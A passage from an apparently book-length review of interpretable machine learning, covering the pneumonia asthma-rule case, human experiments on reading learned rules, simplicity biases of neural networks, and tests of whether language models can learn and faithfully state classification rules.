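Testing on new patients from the same hospitals could not have revealed the fault, because those patients had received the same treatment. If the rules classified an asthmatic patient as low risk and intensive care saved that patient's life, the prediction counted as correct. Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both warned that their models assumed that groups of patients who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. The team therefore already knew about the general weakness of the data, but the asthma rule showed them a particular group for whom the assumption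 failed. Any doctor could see the problem because the rule was a single line about a familiar condition.

### Why the network could hide the same fault

The neural network had 63 inputs (some attributes appeared twice, once as an exact number and once as a range), eight intermediate units and about 600 weights. Each intermediate unit combined the asthma input with the other 62, so no single weight gave the effect of asthma, and the effect could differ from one patient to another.

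Caruana and colleagues are certain that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, but they report no test of this. They could easily have tested it by giving a network pairs of imaginary patients who differed only in asthma and comparing the predicted risks. But they would first have had to think of asthma, and reading a list of 600 weights would not have led them to it.

The network was the most accurate model the project could train. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on one dataset. On the 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02, and Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight models differed by at most one percentage point.

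The team decided that the network was too risky to use on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried about faults that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same false rule about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

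This is a good argument for caution, but the evidence for it is limited. The story appeared in print about twenty years after the event, from a team led by one of the original researchers. The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as an attribute but do not mention the rule. Caruana and colleagues do not report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how much less often they died. A follow-up, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005), again tested models on past records. Nobody knows how many patients the network would have harmed, or whether doctors would have followed its advice to send asthmatic patients home.

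The rules were also harder to read than the story suggests. The final sets had 90 to 427 rules, with 475 conditions on average. A doctor can judge each rule separately, but a patient's result depends on how all the matching rules add up.

### Faults that the first readers missed

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on the same 14,199 patients. Like an explainable boosting machine, it adds up one curve per attribute, and it also has a few charts for pairs of attributes. The model scored 0.857 on the accuracy measure described above, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of the work, describes it as no less accurate than the best neural networks from the 1990s.

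The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, which the 1990s project had not recognised for either condition. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since people with these conditions may get help sooner and receive more intensive care. They do not say whether the earlier rules contained these patterns and readers missed them, or whether the rules never contained them.

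Reading the curves also exposed a quirk in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the records contained no heart rates in that range. The people who compiled the records had entered every normal or missing heart rate as zero, and 91% of the patients had a zero.

Other features of the curves are harder to interpret. The risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because of retirement or a change of health insurance, and again at 86, perhaps by chance or because doctors treat the very old differently. A reader can think of an explanation for almost any bump in a curve. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations and that the shapes would change if they added or removed attributes.

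Repairs need the same caution. A doctor can delete the asthma curve or redraw it to show a higher risk, but the records do not contain the correct value, so a redrawn curve reflects the doctor's judgement. Deleting the asthma curve may not be enough either, because many asthmatic patients also have wheezing or chronic lung disease, which are separate attributes whose curves may carry part of the same pattern.

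### A pneumonia score that hospitals use

Doctors did use one readable model from this research in patient care. In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) used the records of the 14,199 patients to develop a score, now called the Pneumonia Severity Index, that sorts patients into five risk classes. A doctor adds up points for age, other illnesses and abnormal test results, but asthma neither raises nor lowers the score.

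The score also came from hospital patients only, so the same doubt about treating people at home applied to it. Inspecting the points could not settle this, but studying the score in use could. Such studies covered 6,773 patients at 36 sites in five countries and found overall that it improved care. Compared with CURB-65, a shorter, five-item score, it identifies slightly more patients as low risk and is better at predicting who will die.

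These results are much stronger than a story about one bad rule, because they concern what happened when doctors used the score. They are evidence that the score works, but they do not show that it helps if doctors can read it. A computer that reported the same five classes without revealing the points might have done just as well.

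## Experiments on whether people can use the rules they read

To test whether people benefit from seeing a rule such as the pneumonia score, an experiment can give two groups the same predictions and show only one group the rule. Other experiments compare different ways of writing a rule, or compare people who read a learned rule with people who study only the examples.

### What counts as understanding a rule

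Researchers measure understanding in several ways. The table applies them to Quinlan's tree, which calls a Saturday morning suitable if it is overcast, sunny with normal humidity, or rainy without wind:

| Measure | What the reader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| simulation | predicts the output | says "not suitable" for a sunny, humid morning |
| verification | checks whether a given output follows from the rule | agrees that a windy, overcast morning comes out as "suitable" |
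| "what if" | says whether a change would alter the output | says that a rainy, windy morning would become suitable if the wind dropped |
| error detection | notices that the rule gives a bad answer | objects that the tree calls every overcast morning suitable, even in a hurricane |
| learning | does the task better after reading the rule | sorts new mornings without the tree in view |
| rating | says how clear or convincing the rule is | gives it four out of five |

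Simulatability is how well a person does on the simulation task. Someone who does well on it may still lack the other abilities. For example, a person can apply Kearns's rule "has claws" to any animal without seeing that it is a bad rule for lions. The 2019 study *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* combined two of the measures by asking people to calculate the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, first for one input and then for a changed version of it.

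It also matters whether people can still see the rule when they use it. With the rule on the screen, they only have to follow instructions. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets a harder standard, defining a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after they have studied the program briefly and can no longer see it.

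### Showing people the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight attributes. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats, and the two versions made the same predictions for almost all of them.

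For each flat, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-attribute formula were much better than the other groups at predicting the model's output. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. But these people followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-attribute version. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary flats, where the model was more accurate than they were.

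Seeing a formula also made people worse at correcting a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it gave a very high price to a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which used typical US prices. The researchers invented the flat, so it had no true price, but people who had no model thought it was worth less than the model's price.

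The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some people that the flat was unusual, and the gap almost disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people shown the formula in the first two experiments.

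The people who saw the eight-attribute formula were the worst at predicting its output, although they had all the information needed to calculate it. Presumably few of them did the arithmetic. If-then rules need no arithmetic, so these results may not apply to rule lists and small trees. The results do show that people can be good at simulating a model without being any better at knowing when to trust it.

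### Tables, trees, lists and sets

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, decision trees and if-then rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. A decision table has an entry for each combination of conditions, so a reader can look up a case without following branches. In credit-scoring tasks, people answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules, and most preferred tables. Larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) also found that people had more trouble with more complex trees in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*.

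The order of the rules in a list also causes difficulty for readers. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec tested this in a 2016 experiment that Muggleton and colleagues review. Each of the 47 participants, all Stanford students taking a data mining course, saw rules for diagnosing diseases, written either as a rule list or as a rule set, in which each rule can stand alone.

| | Rule set | Rule list |
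|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions of a disease's patients | 81% | 17% |
| Time to write a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |

People reading lists often applied a rule without noticing the exceptions made by the rules above it. In the earlier list for round objects except the large blue one, for example, someone who reads only "if round, yes" will wrongly include that object. The rearrest list that CORELS produced avoids this problem because every rule before the default gives the answer "yes", so the order of those rules doesn't matter.

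The experiment did not isolate the effect of order, because the researchers' own program had learned the set and a different program had learned the list from the same data. The list also had no rules for two of the six diseases. Still, these students knew what "if-then-else" means, and five in six of their descriptions of the list were wrong, even though people often call such lists readable.

### What slows a reader down

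Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote their own rule sets so that they could change one thing at a time. The rules stated which foods or medicines suited an alien under various conditions, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants did simulation, verification and "what if" tasks with the rules in front of them.

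Some rule sets included new concepts. For example, a rule set for Saturday mornings might define "muggy" as "sunny with high humidity" and then use "muggy" in later rules. The alternative is to write "sunny with high humidity" out in full each time. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| one more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
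| writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |
| one more line of rules | +1.0 second | +1.2 seconds |
| one more item in each rule's output | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| one more repetition of each condition | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |

The effect of repetition could easily be due to chance. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. This comparison is slightly biased against new concepts, because every question required readers to use all of them, but readers could skip lines that did not apply.

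Because naming a concept slowed people down, a program that invents terms to shorten its rules may make the rules harder to use. But the terms in that experiment were new to the readers. In an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, 78 students read short programs that defined family relations under meaningless names. Students who recognised a relation answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.8 out of 7, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.1. Adding a separate definition of "parent" did not help in general. It may have helped with "great-grandparent", where it replaces eight rules with three, but only under the hardest conditions, and that result could be due to chance. A name seems to help readers mainly when they already know the concept, as with Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's participants, who could describe three switches as "all on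 or all off".

People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer "what if" questions than simulation questions, and they got more of them wrong. The form of the rules had no significant effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed. Ratings of difficulty mostly followed the time taken. But people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so their ratings may reflect a dislike of slow questions.

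### Longer rules can be more convincing

Most programs that learn rules prefer short ones, partly because short rules are less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) question whether people share this preference. They distinguish how accurately people can apply a rule (its comprehensibility) from how likely people are to accept it (its plausibility).

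The rule "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants among animals, but it gives little idea of what elephants are like. Adding large ears, tusks and grey skin describes them more fully. Rule learners usually produce the short kind of rule. On a well-known mushroom dataset, one program's first rule was that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous. It covered 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Another program, which was less likely to stop at the first condition that worked, required a white veil, close gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Its rule covered 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and, again, no edible ones.

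Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of learned rules about mushrooms, traffic deaths, films and the quality of life in cities, and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. Across five experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements. There was no sign that people preferred shorter rules, and on two of the four topics they weakly preferred longer ones. One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it.

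This is consistent with the finding that long rules are slower to use, because nobody had to apply these rules. The researchers also told people not to worry about whether the rules were true, and chose topics where people could not easily tell. The preference for longer rules may therefore show only that extra detail persuades people who can't check it.

When a rule seems implausible, as "has claws" does for lions, that is sometimes a useful warning. But a long rule can also be wrong, and its detail might make people less likely to question it.

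### Learning from a machine's rules

In 1988 Donald Michie, who had posed the chess problem behind ID3, proposed three levels of machine learning. Muggleton and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Level | What the program must do |
|---|---|
| weak | predict better as it gets more data |
| strong | also state what it has learned in symbols |
| ultra-strong | also teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study only the data |

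A neural network that only makes predictions is a weak learner, while ID3 and CORELS are strong learners. The form of a program's output is not enough to make the program ultra-strong, because that test depends on what people can do after reading the output.

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first such test, using Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. They gave 43 students a set of made-up chemical facts and asked which pairs of substances had a certain property. The hidden concept had the same structure as "grandparent". A pair had the property if two links led from one substance to the other, and each link could be either of two kinds. Writing out this concept takes four rules.

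Half of the students first tried to work out the concept from labelled pairs. Thirteen of these 22 wrote down a rule, and only one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs, and 5.24 after they read Metagol's rules. Practice is unlikely to explain the gain, because the other half of the students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

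The effect is large, but the test favoured the program. All the students had studied Prolog, the programming language in which Metagol wrote its rules. The concept was also hard to find but easy to apply once stated, which is when reading a rule should help. A person who knew the concept could presumably have taught it just as well.

### When an explanation makes people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tried the same approach with strategies for noughts and crosses. In three trials with the ordinary game, explanations had no consistent effect, perhaps because most adults already play it well. The researchers then disguised it as the Island Game, in which players win by occupying all of one island or collecting three of the same resource. A learning program produced rules for positions that a player could win in one, two or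 three moves.

The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

| Win in | Rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| one move | complete a line | none detected |
| two moves | make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none | better (p = 0.028) |
| three moves | make exactly one pair; once your opponent has blocked it and you have no pair left, use the two-move rule | worse (p = 0.005) |

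These results come from 58 people whose starting scores were near the average. Half saw worked explanations of nine practice positions, and half saw only the right answers. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect. Since there were three kinds of position, a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.017, a threshold that only the harmful effect meets, not the beneficial one.

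Ai and colleagues propose that a rule helps people only if it is small enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem without it. They call these limits a "cognitive window". The one-move rule fails the second condition because spotting a winning move is already easy, and the three-move rule is too large to learn.

They measure a rule's size by the number of programs that a learner would have to search to find it. For a program of n rules, this is

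mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n),

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p the number of basic concepts, and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. Here m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number by 32. Two rules give 1,024 programs, four give about a million, and the seven needed for a three-move win give 34 billion. People's written descriptions of their strategies suggested a limit of two rules for the online participants and four for a small group of students.

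The window fits the results, but the researchers estimated its limits from the same experiment. The formula also assumes that people who have read a rule still have to search for it among all the possible rules, which may not be how reading works. The harm from the three-move explanation may have a simpler cause, since people who remember only half of a long strategy could do worse than people who trust their own judgement.

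### Explanations written by language models

In these experiments, people wrote the explanations by hand from the program's rules. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write them instead. A program learned to find the faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. This is the same idea as asking Aldo about the day that divides the remaining rules evenly. Several language models then turned the program into plain English, and language models also scored the results.

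The model judges gave these explanations higher scores than the handwritten ones from earlier experiments, including those for the Island Game. But some high-scoring explanations made the serious error of ignoring the circuit's structure. The researchers themselves checked the best-scoring explanations and picked correct ones for the experiment.

The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short ones by experts. All three groups then chose tests for new circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

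The researchers also looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first test question. On circuits, those with expert explanations did better than those with no explanations, by about 1.1 standard deviations, and better than those with the language models' explanations, by about 1.0. The language models' explanations were no better than no explanations. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, so the effect may be smaller or absent in a new experiment.

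The experts' explanations were short and stated the main rule for choosing a test, while the language models' were longer. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of who wrote an explanation from the effect of its length. It also used models from early 2025 and before, and newer ones might write better explanations. The mismatch between scores and learning matters beyond this experiment. The judges' criteria included depth and level of detail, which may hinder learners, so a high score from a language model is not evidence that people will learn from an explanation.

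*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems that make discoveries should aim to be ultra-strong learners, and warns that a language model's fluent account may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. In the circuit experiment, the researchers could compare each explanation with the program it described, but there may be no such program behind a language model's own discovery. Michie's test would not detect such a mismatch, because a person can learn a useful rule from an explanation even if the model used a different one.

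### Paid volunteers and experts

Most of these participants were students or online workers who spent an hour or less on the task. Some of the experiments were designed so that participants' prior knowledge wouldn't help, which is why Lage and colleagues made their task about invented aliens. They also excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, nearly all for failing practice questions. Experiments like these are a good way to find out which rules are easy to follow, but they can't show how well people spot a rule that conflicts with what they know. The Pittsburgh team recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because it conflicted with what they knew.

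Experts might do better than volunteers because they know more about the subject, or worse because they have less time. The few results on experts are mixed. Ai and colleagues note that chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees that ID3 learned for endgames. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts found learned rules more plausible when a program added supporting facts that the rules did not need. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of a system that advises on medical decisions, in which very detailed explanations made people trust the system more but also rely on it too much. People given short explanations or none did not over-rely on it, but they trusted it less.

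False explanations can also mislead people who know the subject. *How do I fool you?* describes a 2019 experiment in which misleading explanations of a black box changed how much experts in the field trusted it. An expert can judge whether a stated rule is sensible, but not whether the black box follows it.

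## Controlled tests of neural networks and language models as learners

An experimenter who chooses the concept in advance can check both what a neural network or language model learned and whether its self-reports are accurate. The experimenter labels some objects according to the concept, gives them to the model, and tests it on others. Small yes-or-no concepts suit this work because the experimenter can often list every object and every rival rule.

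### A preference that exists before training

A large enough network can represent any concept on a small set of attributes, so its inductive bias must explain why it learns one concept that fits the examples rather than another. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measures this bias directly. Occam's razor is the principle that the simplest adequate explanation is the best one.

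One experiment used seven two-valued attributes, which give 128 objects and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) concepts. The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random, recorded which of the 128 objects it accepted, and repeated this 100 million times. Because the network had seen no examples, the number of times a concept turned up shows how strongly the network's design favours it.

Some concepts turned up many times in the 100 million draws, which would almost certainly have contained no repeats if all concepts were equally likely. The frequencies followed a curve on which the most common concept accounts for about 1% of the draws, the second most common for about 0.5%, and the tenth for about 0.1%.

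The concepts that random networks produced most often were simple. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity by writing a concept's 128 answers as a string of 0s and 1s, in a fixed order, and calculating how much a compression method could shorten it. The probability of each concept with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K). But the number of such concepts grows roughly as 2^K, so a random network is about equally likely to produce a concept at any level of complexity. The examples then rule out the concepts that don't fit them.

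To find out whether this preference matters, the researchers weakened it. In networks built from one common kind of unit, drawing the starting weights from a wider range makes complex concepts more likely. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 objects until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64:

| Learner | Simple target concept | Very complex target concept |
|---|---|---|
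| network with the usual preference | few errors | poor |
| network with a weakened preference | many more errors | poor |
| random choice among the 2⁶⁴ concepts that fit | right half the time | right half the time |

Even the weakened network gave the simplest concepts about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was not enough because complex concepts outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor.

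The concept the usual network adopted most often was simpler than the target, while the weakened network tended to adopt a more complex one. Both concepts fitted all 64 examples, so no one could have detected either mistake from the training data.

### Concepts that networks find hard

Every learner is right about half the time on unseen objects, averaged over all possible concepts. A network that beats chance on simple concepts must therefore do worse than chance on some others. One of these is parity, in which membership depends on whether the number of attributes with a certain value is even or odd. Parity with three attributes is Type VI, the hardest of the six types for people.

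The 2023 version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested networks on objects with five attributes, showing them 16 of the 32 possible objects. The networks did worse than random guessing on parity, where changing any one attribute changes the answer. The objects most similar to a member are therefore all non-members, so a learner that generalises from similar objects will be systematically wrong. With seven attributes, the networks did learn parity after seeing 100 of the 128 objects.

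Another concept in these tests had answers that compress very well because they are "yes, no, no, yes" repeated eight times. It never appeared in 100 million random draws, and networks that saw 16 examples of it did not generalise well. In the order the researchers listed the objects, this pattern means the answer is "yes" when the last two attributes have the same value. This is a Type II concept, like "both red and round, or neither", with three irrelevant attributes added. So a concept that is simple by one measure can still be one that networks rarely produce.

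Sensitivity may be a better guide here. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, define it as the sum, over all the attributes, of the probability that changing that attribute changes the answer. For "red" the sum is 1, because only colour matters and it always matters. The six types work out as follows:

| Type | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

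A learner that favours low sensitivity should find Type II harder than Types III and IV. People showed this order of difficulty with Nosofsky and Palmeri's colour patches. Earlier experiments reviewed by Peters and colleagues found that transformers, the kind of network most language models use, also tend to favour low-sensitivity concepts.

### More examples and worse attributes

The sample bound's guarantee that extra examples can only help applies to a network only if it also has time to learn from them. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers on parity concepts in which about half of the attributes mattered. In one comparison, the results got worse when Paren doubled the network's width and the number of training steps and raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000. The smaller network had gone through each example about 320 times, and the larger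 one only about 21 times.

With the larger datasets, the transformers' accuracy was low even on the training examples, so they had not finished learning. When Paren lengthened training in proportion to the data, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Plain feedforward networks, which pass each object through a series of layers, learned complex parities better as the data grew but were more easily misled by unreliable attributes. The comparison is uneven because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings.

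Noise can also make the wrong rule the best one. Suppose the concept is "red, round and large", all eight objects are equally common, and someone records each attribute wrongly one time in four. An object recorded as large, red and round really is one only (3/4)³ = 42% of the time. The best prediction for it is therefore "no", and so is the best prediction for every other object:

| Rule applied to the recorded attributes | Accuracy on noisy records | Accuracy on correct records |
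|---|---|---|
| red, round and large | 85.5% | 100% |
| nothing is a member | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Quinlan saw the same effect with decision trees. To test it on transformers, Peters and colleagues trained them on objects with randomly flipped attributes and correct labels, then tested them on objects without errors. The transformers often recovered parities of a few attributes. They also recovered majority rules, where the answer is "yes" if more than half of the relevant attributes have a certain value. For majority rules over five of twenty attributes, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 networks of an older design.

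Parity and majority are special because for them the true rule is also the best rule for predicting noisy records. On randomly chosen rules about a few attributes, the transformers typically failed to find the true rule, although their accuracy on new noisy data was close to the best possible. Testing them on more data of the same kind would therefore not have revealed the failure. In cases built so that a simpler wrong rule predicted the noisy data about as well as the true one, transformers got stuck on the wrong rule.

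### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a concept from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) begins by studying this in transformers trained only on this task. Each training sequence contained labelled objects for a newly chosen concept, and the network had to predict each label from the examples before it, so the network was learning a method for learning concepts.

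The table compares these transformers with two simpler learners. One was a feedforward network trained on the examples, and the other copied the label of the most similar example:

| Concepts | Examples seen | Transformer | Feedforward network | Most similar example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conjunctions, 28 attributes | 69 | 100% | 94% | 81% |
| three-term DNFs, 28 attributes | 99 | 95% | 91% | 80% |
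| majority rules, 28 attributes | 99 | 92% | 84% | 68% |
| parity of 2 attributes out of 10 | 139 | 54% | 100% | 82% |
| parity of 3 attributes out of 20 | 139 | 49% | 50% | 55% |

For conjunctions over 28 attributes, the sample bound is 338 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The transformers needed far fewer, but the bound holds for any source of examples, and the transformers had trained on examples from the same source as the test.

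The transformers failed on parity despite having enough examples. Each labelled object gives one equation about which attributes count, and the standard method for solving such equations would find the answer from 139 of them, but the transformers had not learned that method.

Transformers did better when researchers chose the examples. A teaching sequence is a set of examples that only one concept in the class fits. A conjunction of k literals can be taught with k + 2 examples. To teach "red and round" in the eight-object world, a teacher can show the large red round object and the small red round one as members, then the large blue round one and the large red square one as non-members. The first two examples show that size does not matter, and each of the others shows that one literal is necessary. Transformers trained on such sequences classified all later objects correctly as soon as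 the teaching sequence ended, even for parities with few relevant attributes. For certain kinds of concept, one transformer learned two methods and used the one that needs fewer examples when the prompt began with a teaching sequence.

The researchers also gave such problems to GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, language models that had not been trained specifically on the task. The models did about as well as a method that copies the label of the most similar example. There were so many possible problems that the same ones were very unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

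*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tested whether the concepts that were hard for Feldman's subjects are also hard for language models. The researchers invented a word, "bnik", gave the model 20 labelled examples of its use, and asked it to judge a new case. For example, Alice does not have "bnik of the apples" if she has 3 out of 10, but she does if she has 10 out of 15. The researchers measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest definition, so "less than 5" counts as 1 and "between 5 and 10" counts as 3 (two comparisons and an "and").

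| Model | Accuracy, complexity 1 | Accuracy, complexity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion weights | 90% | 74% |

Accuracy fell with complexity in all four models tested, though the trend was not quite statistically significant for the largest. This resembles the human pattern, but the study used different concepts and a different measure from Feldman's. The trend is also weak evidence that the models are biased toward simple rules, because every concept came with 20 examples and a complex concept may need more.

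These models came out in 2024 or earlier (GPT-4 in 2023), so their scores are weak evidence of how 2026 models would perform. The test designs and their flaws are still more relevant than the scores.

### When two rules fit

Overall accuracy does not show which rule a model has learned. In the bnik example, "more than half" and "more than five" both fit the two cases given. Asking about 10 apples out of 20 distinguishes them, because the answer is "no" under the first rule and "yes" under the second.

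*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 favors the simpler of two rules that fit the same examples. Each object was a string of five to seven digits, each 0 or 1. The simple rule copied the first digit, and the more complex rule took the majority of three digits. The researchers showed GPT-4 examples on which the rules agreed, then asked about a string on which they disagreed. Over 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers mostly followed the simple rule.

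As a control, they also labelled examples by the majority rule, choosing strings on which the first digit gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 then agreed more with the majority rule, and the researchers concluded that it could use the complex rule when only that rule fitted. But if the two rules disagreed on every example in those prompts, as the paper's description implies, then "the opposite of the first digit" also fits every example and gives the same answer as the majority rule on the final question. GPT-4 might have used this one-attribute rule and never the majority rule. Including some examples where the two original rules agree would have ruled this out.

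The simple rule also always concerned the first digit, so that digit's position could partly explain the results. Moving the rule to other positions would test this.

Deora and colleagues found a similar preference in small transformers they trained on sequences of symbols. In some sequences the next symbol depended only on the last one, and in others it depended on the last three. A process of the second kind can exactly reproduce any process of the first kind. After training on both, a transformer given a sequence of the first kind based its predictions on only the last symbol.

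Their explanation, like Rational Rules, is Bayesian. With three symbols, a process that depends on the last symbol has 6 adjustable probabilities, and one that depends on the last three has 54. The more flexible process can produce many more kinds of sequence, so it assigns less probability to any one of them. When both fit a sequence about equally well, the simpler process is more probable.

But transformers trained only on the complex kind did not show this preference when given a simple sequence. The preference here came from the mixture of tasks in training, whereas the one that Mingard and colleagues measured was present before any training. Test results from one model are therefore a poor guide to a model with a different training history.

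### Testing a stated rule

The same method can test whether a model's stated rule is faithful. Suppose a language model's prompt contains two red round objects labelled as members and two blue squares labelled as non-members. The model gives "red" as its rule.

The other four objects have no labels, so 2⁴ = 16 concepts fit the examples. Only the unlabelled objects can separate them. The table shows seven of the sixteen:

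| Rule | Large red square | Large blue round | Small red square | Small blue round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red (the stated rule) | yes | no | yes | no |
| round | no | yes | no | yes |
| red and round | no | no | no | no |
| red or round | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| red and (round or large) | yes | no | no | no |
| red, or small and round | yes | no | yes | yes |
| red if large, round if small | yes | no | no | yes |

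The investigator tests the two large objects first. If the model accepts the red square and rejects the blue round one, that rules out "round", "red and round" and "red or round", leaving "red" and the last three rules in the table. The model's answers on the two small objects then show which of these four rules it is using. If it accepts both, it is using "red, or small and round", and the stated rule would be unfaithful even though it matches the model's answers on seven of the eight objects.

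The investigator should ask about each object in a fresh copy of the original prompt, because an earlier question and its answer could act as another example. The prompt should also leave out the model's stated rule, because the model might simply apply it, as GPT-4 may have done in the experiment by Loo and colleagues.

A model's answers may also vary. If it follows its rule 90% of the time and makes random errors otherwise, each answer on an object where two rules disagree favours one of them by 9 to 1. If eight out of ten such answers agree with the stated rule and two with a rival, together they favour the stated rule by 9⁶, or about 530,000, to 1. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be if the model has particular difficulty with, say, small objects.

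With thirty attributes, nobody can test every object, so the investigator has to think of plausible rival rules the model may have learned and build objects that those rules classify differently. Random objects from the usual source would rarely help if two attributes nearly always occur together. But an object invented to have one attribute without the other may be so unusual that the model's answer is little evidence of how it handles ordinary objects.

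### Can a model say which rule it is using?

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, compared how well models classify strings with how well they state the rule. They wrote 29 kinds of short rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit", for strings of five words or numbers. Given labelled strings, a model had to label a new one in one prompt and state the rule in another.

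To check that a model was following the intended rule, the researchers altered the test strings in 15 ways designed to separate that rule from similar ones. For example, they replaced "cat" with the Spanish "gato", moved a word to another position, or changed "paris" to "parisian". A model that had learned "mentions a cat in any language" would accept the string with "gato", which the intended rule excludes. If a model stated a different rule that described its answers well on both ordinary and altered strings, they counted it as correct.

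They scored each model on the three rules it classified best:

| Model | Labels right on altered strings | Chose the right rule from two | Stated the rule in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion weights) | below 90% | about chance | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | 90% | about chance | 7% |
| GPT-4 | above 90% | 100% | 72% |

The gap between sorting examples and stating the rule is much like the one in Hislop's experiment with paintings. GPT-4 mostly eliminated this gap, but only on the three rules that were easiest for it.

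The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on labelled strings, until it classified more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten of the rules. When asked to state those rules, it failed on all 200 attempts. Even after training on correct explanations of the rules, it failed every time on seven of the ten rules, and its accuracy exceeded 15% on only one. It did better at choosing between two given rules, where the extra training raised its accuracy above chance on nine of the ten.

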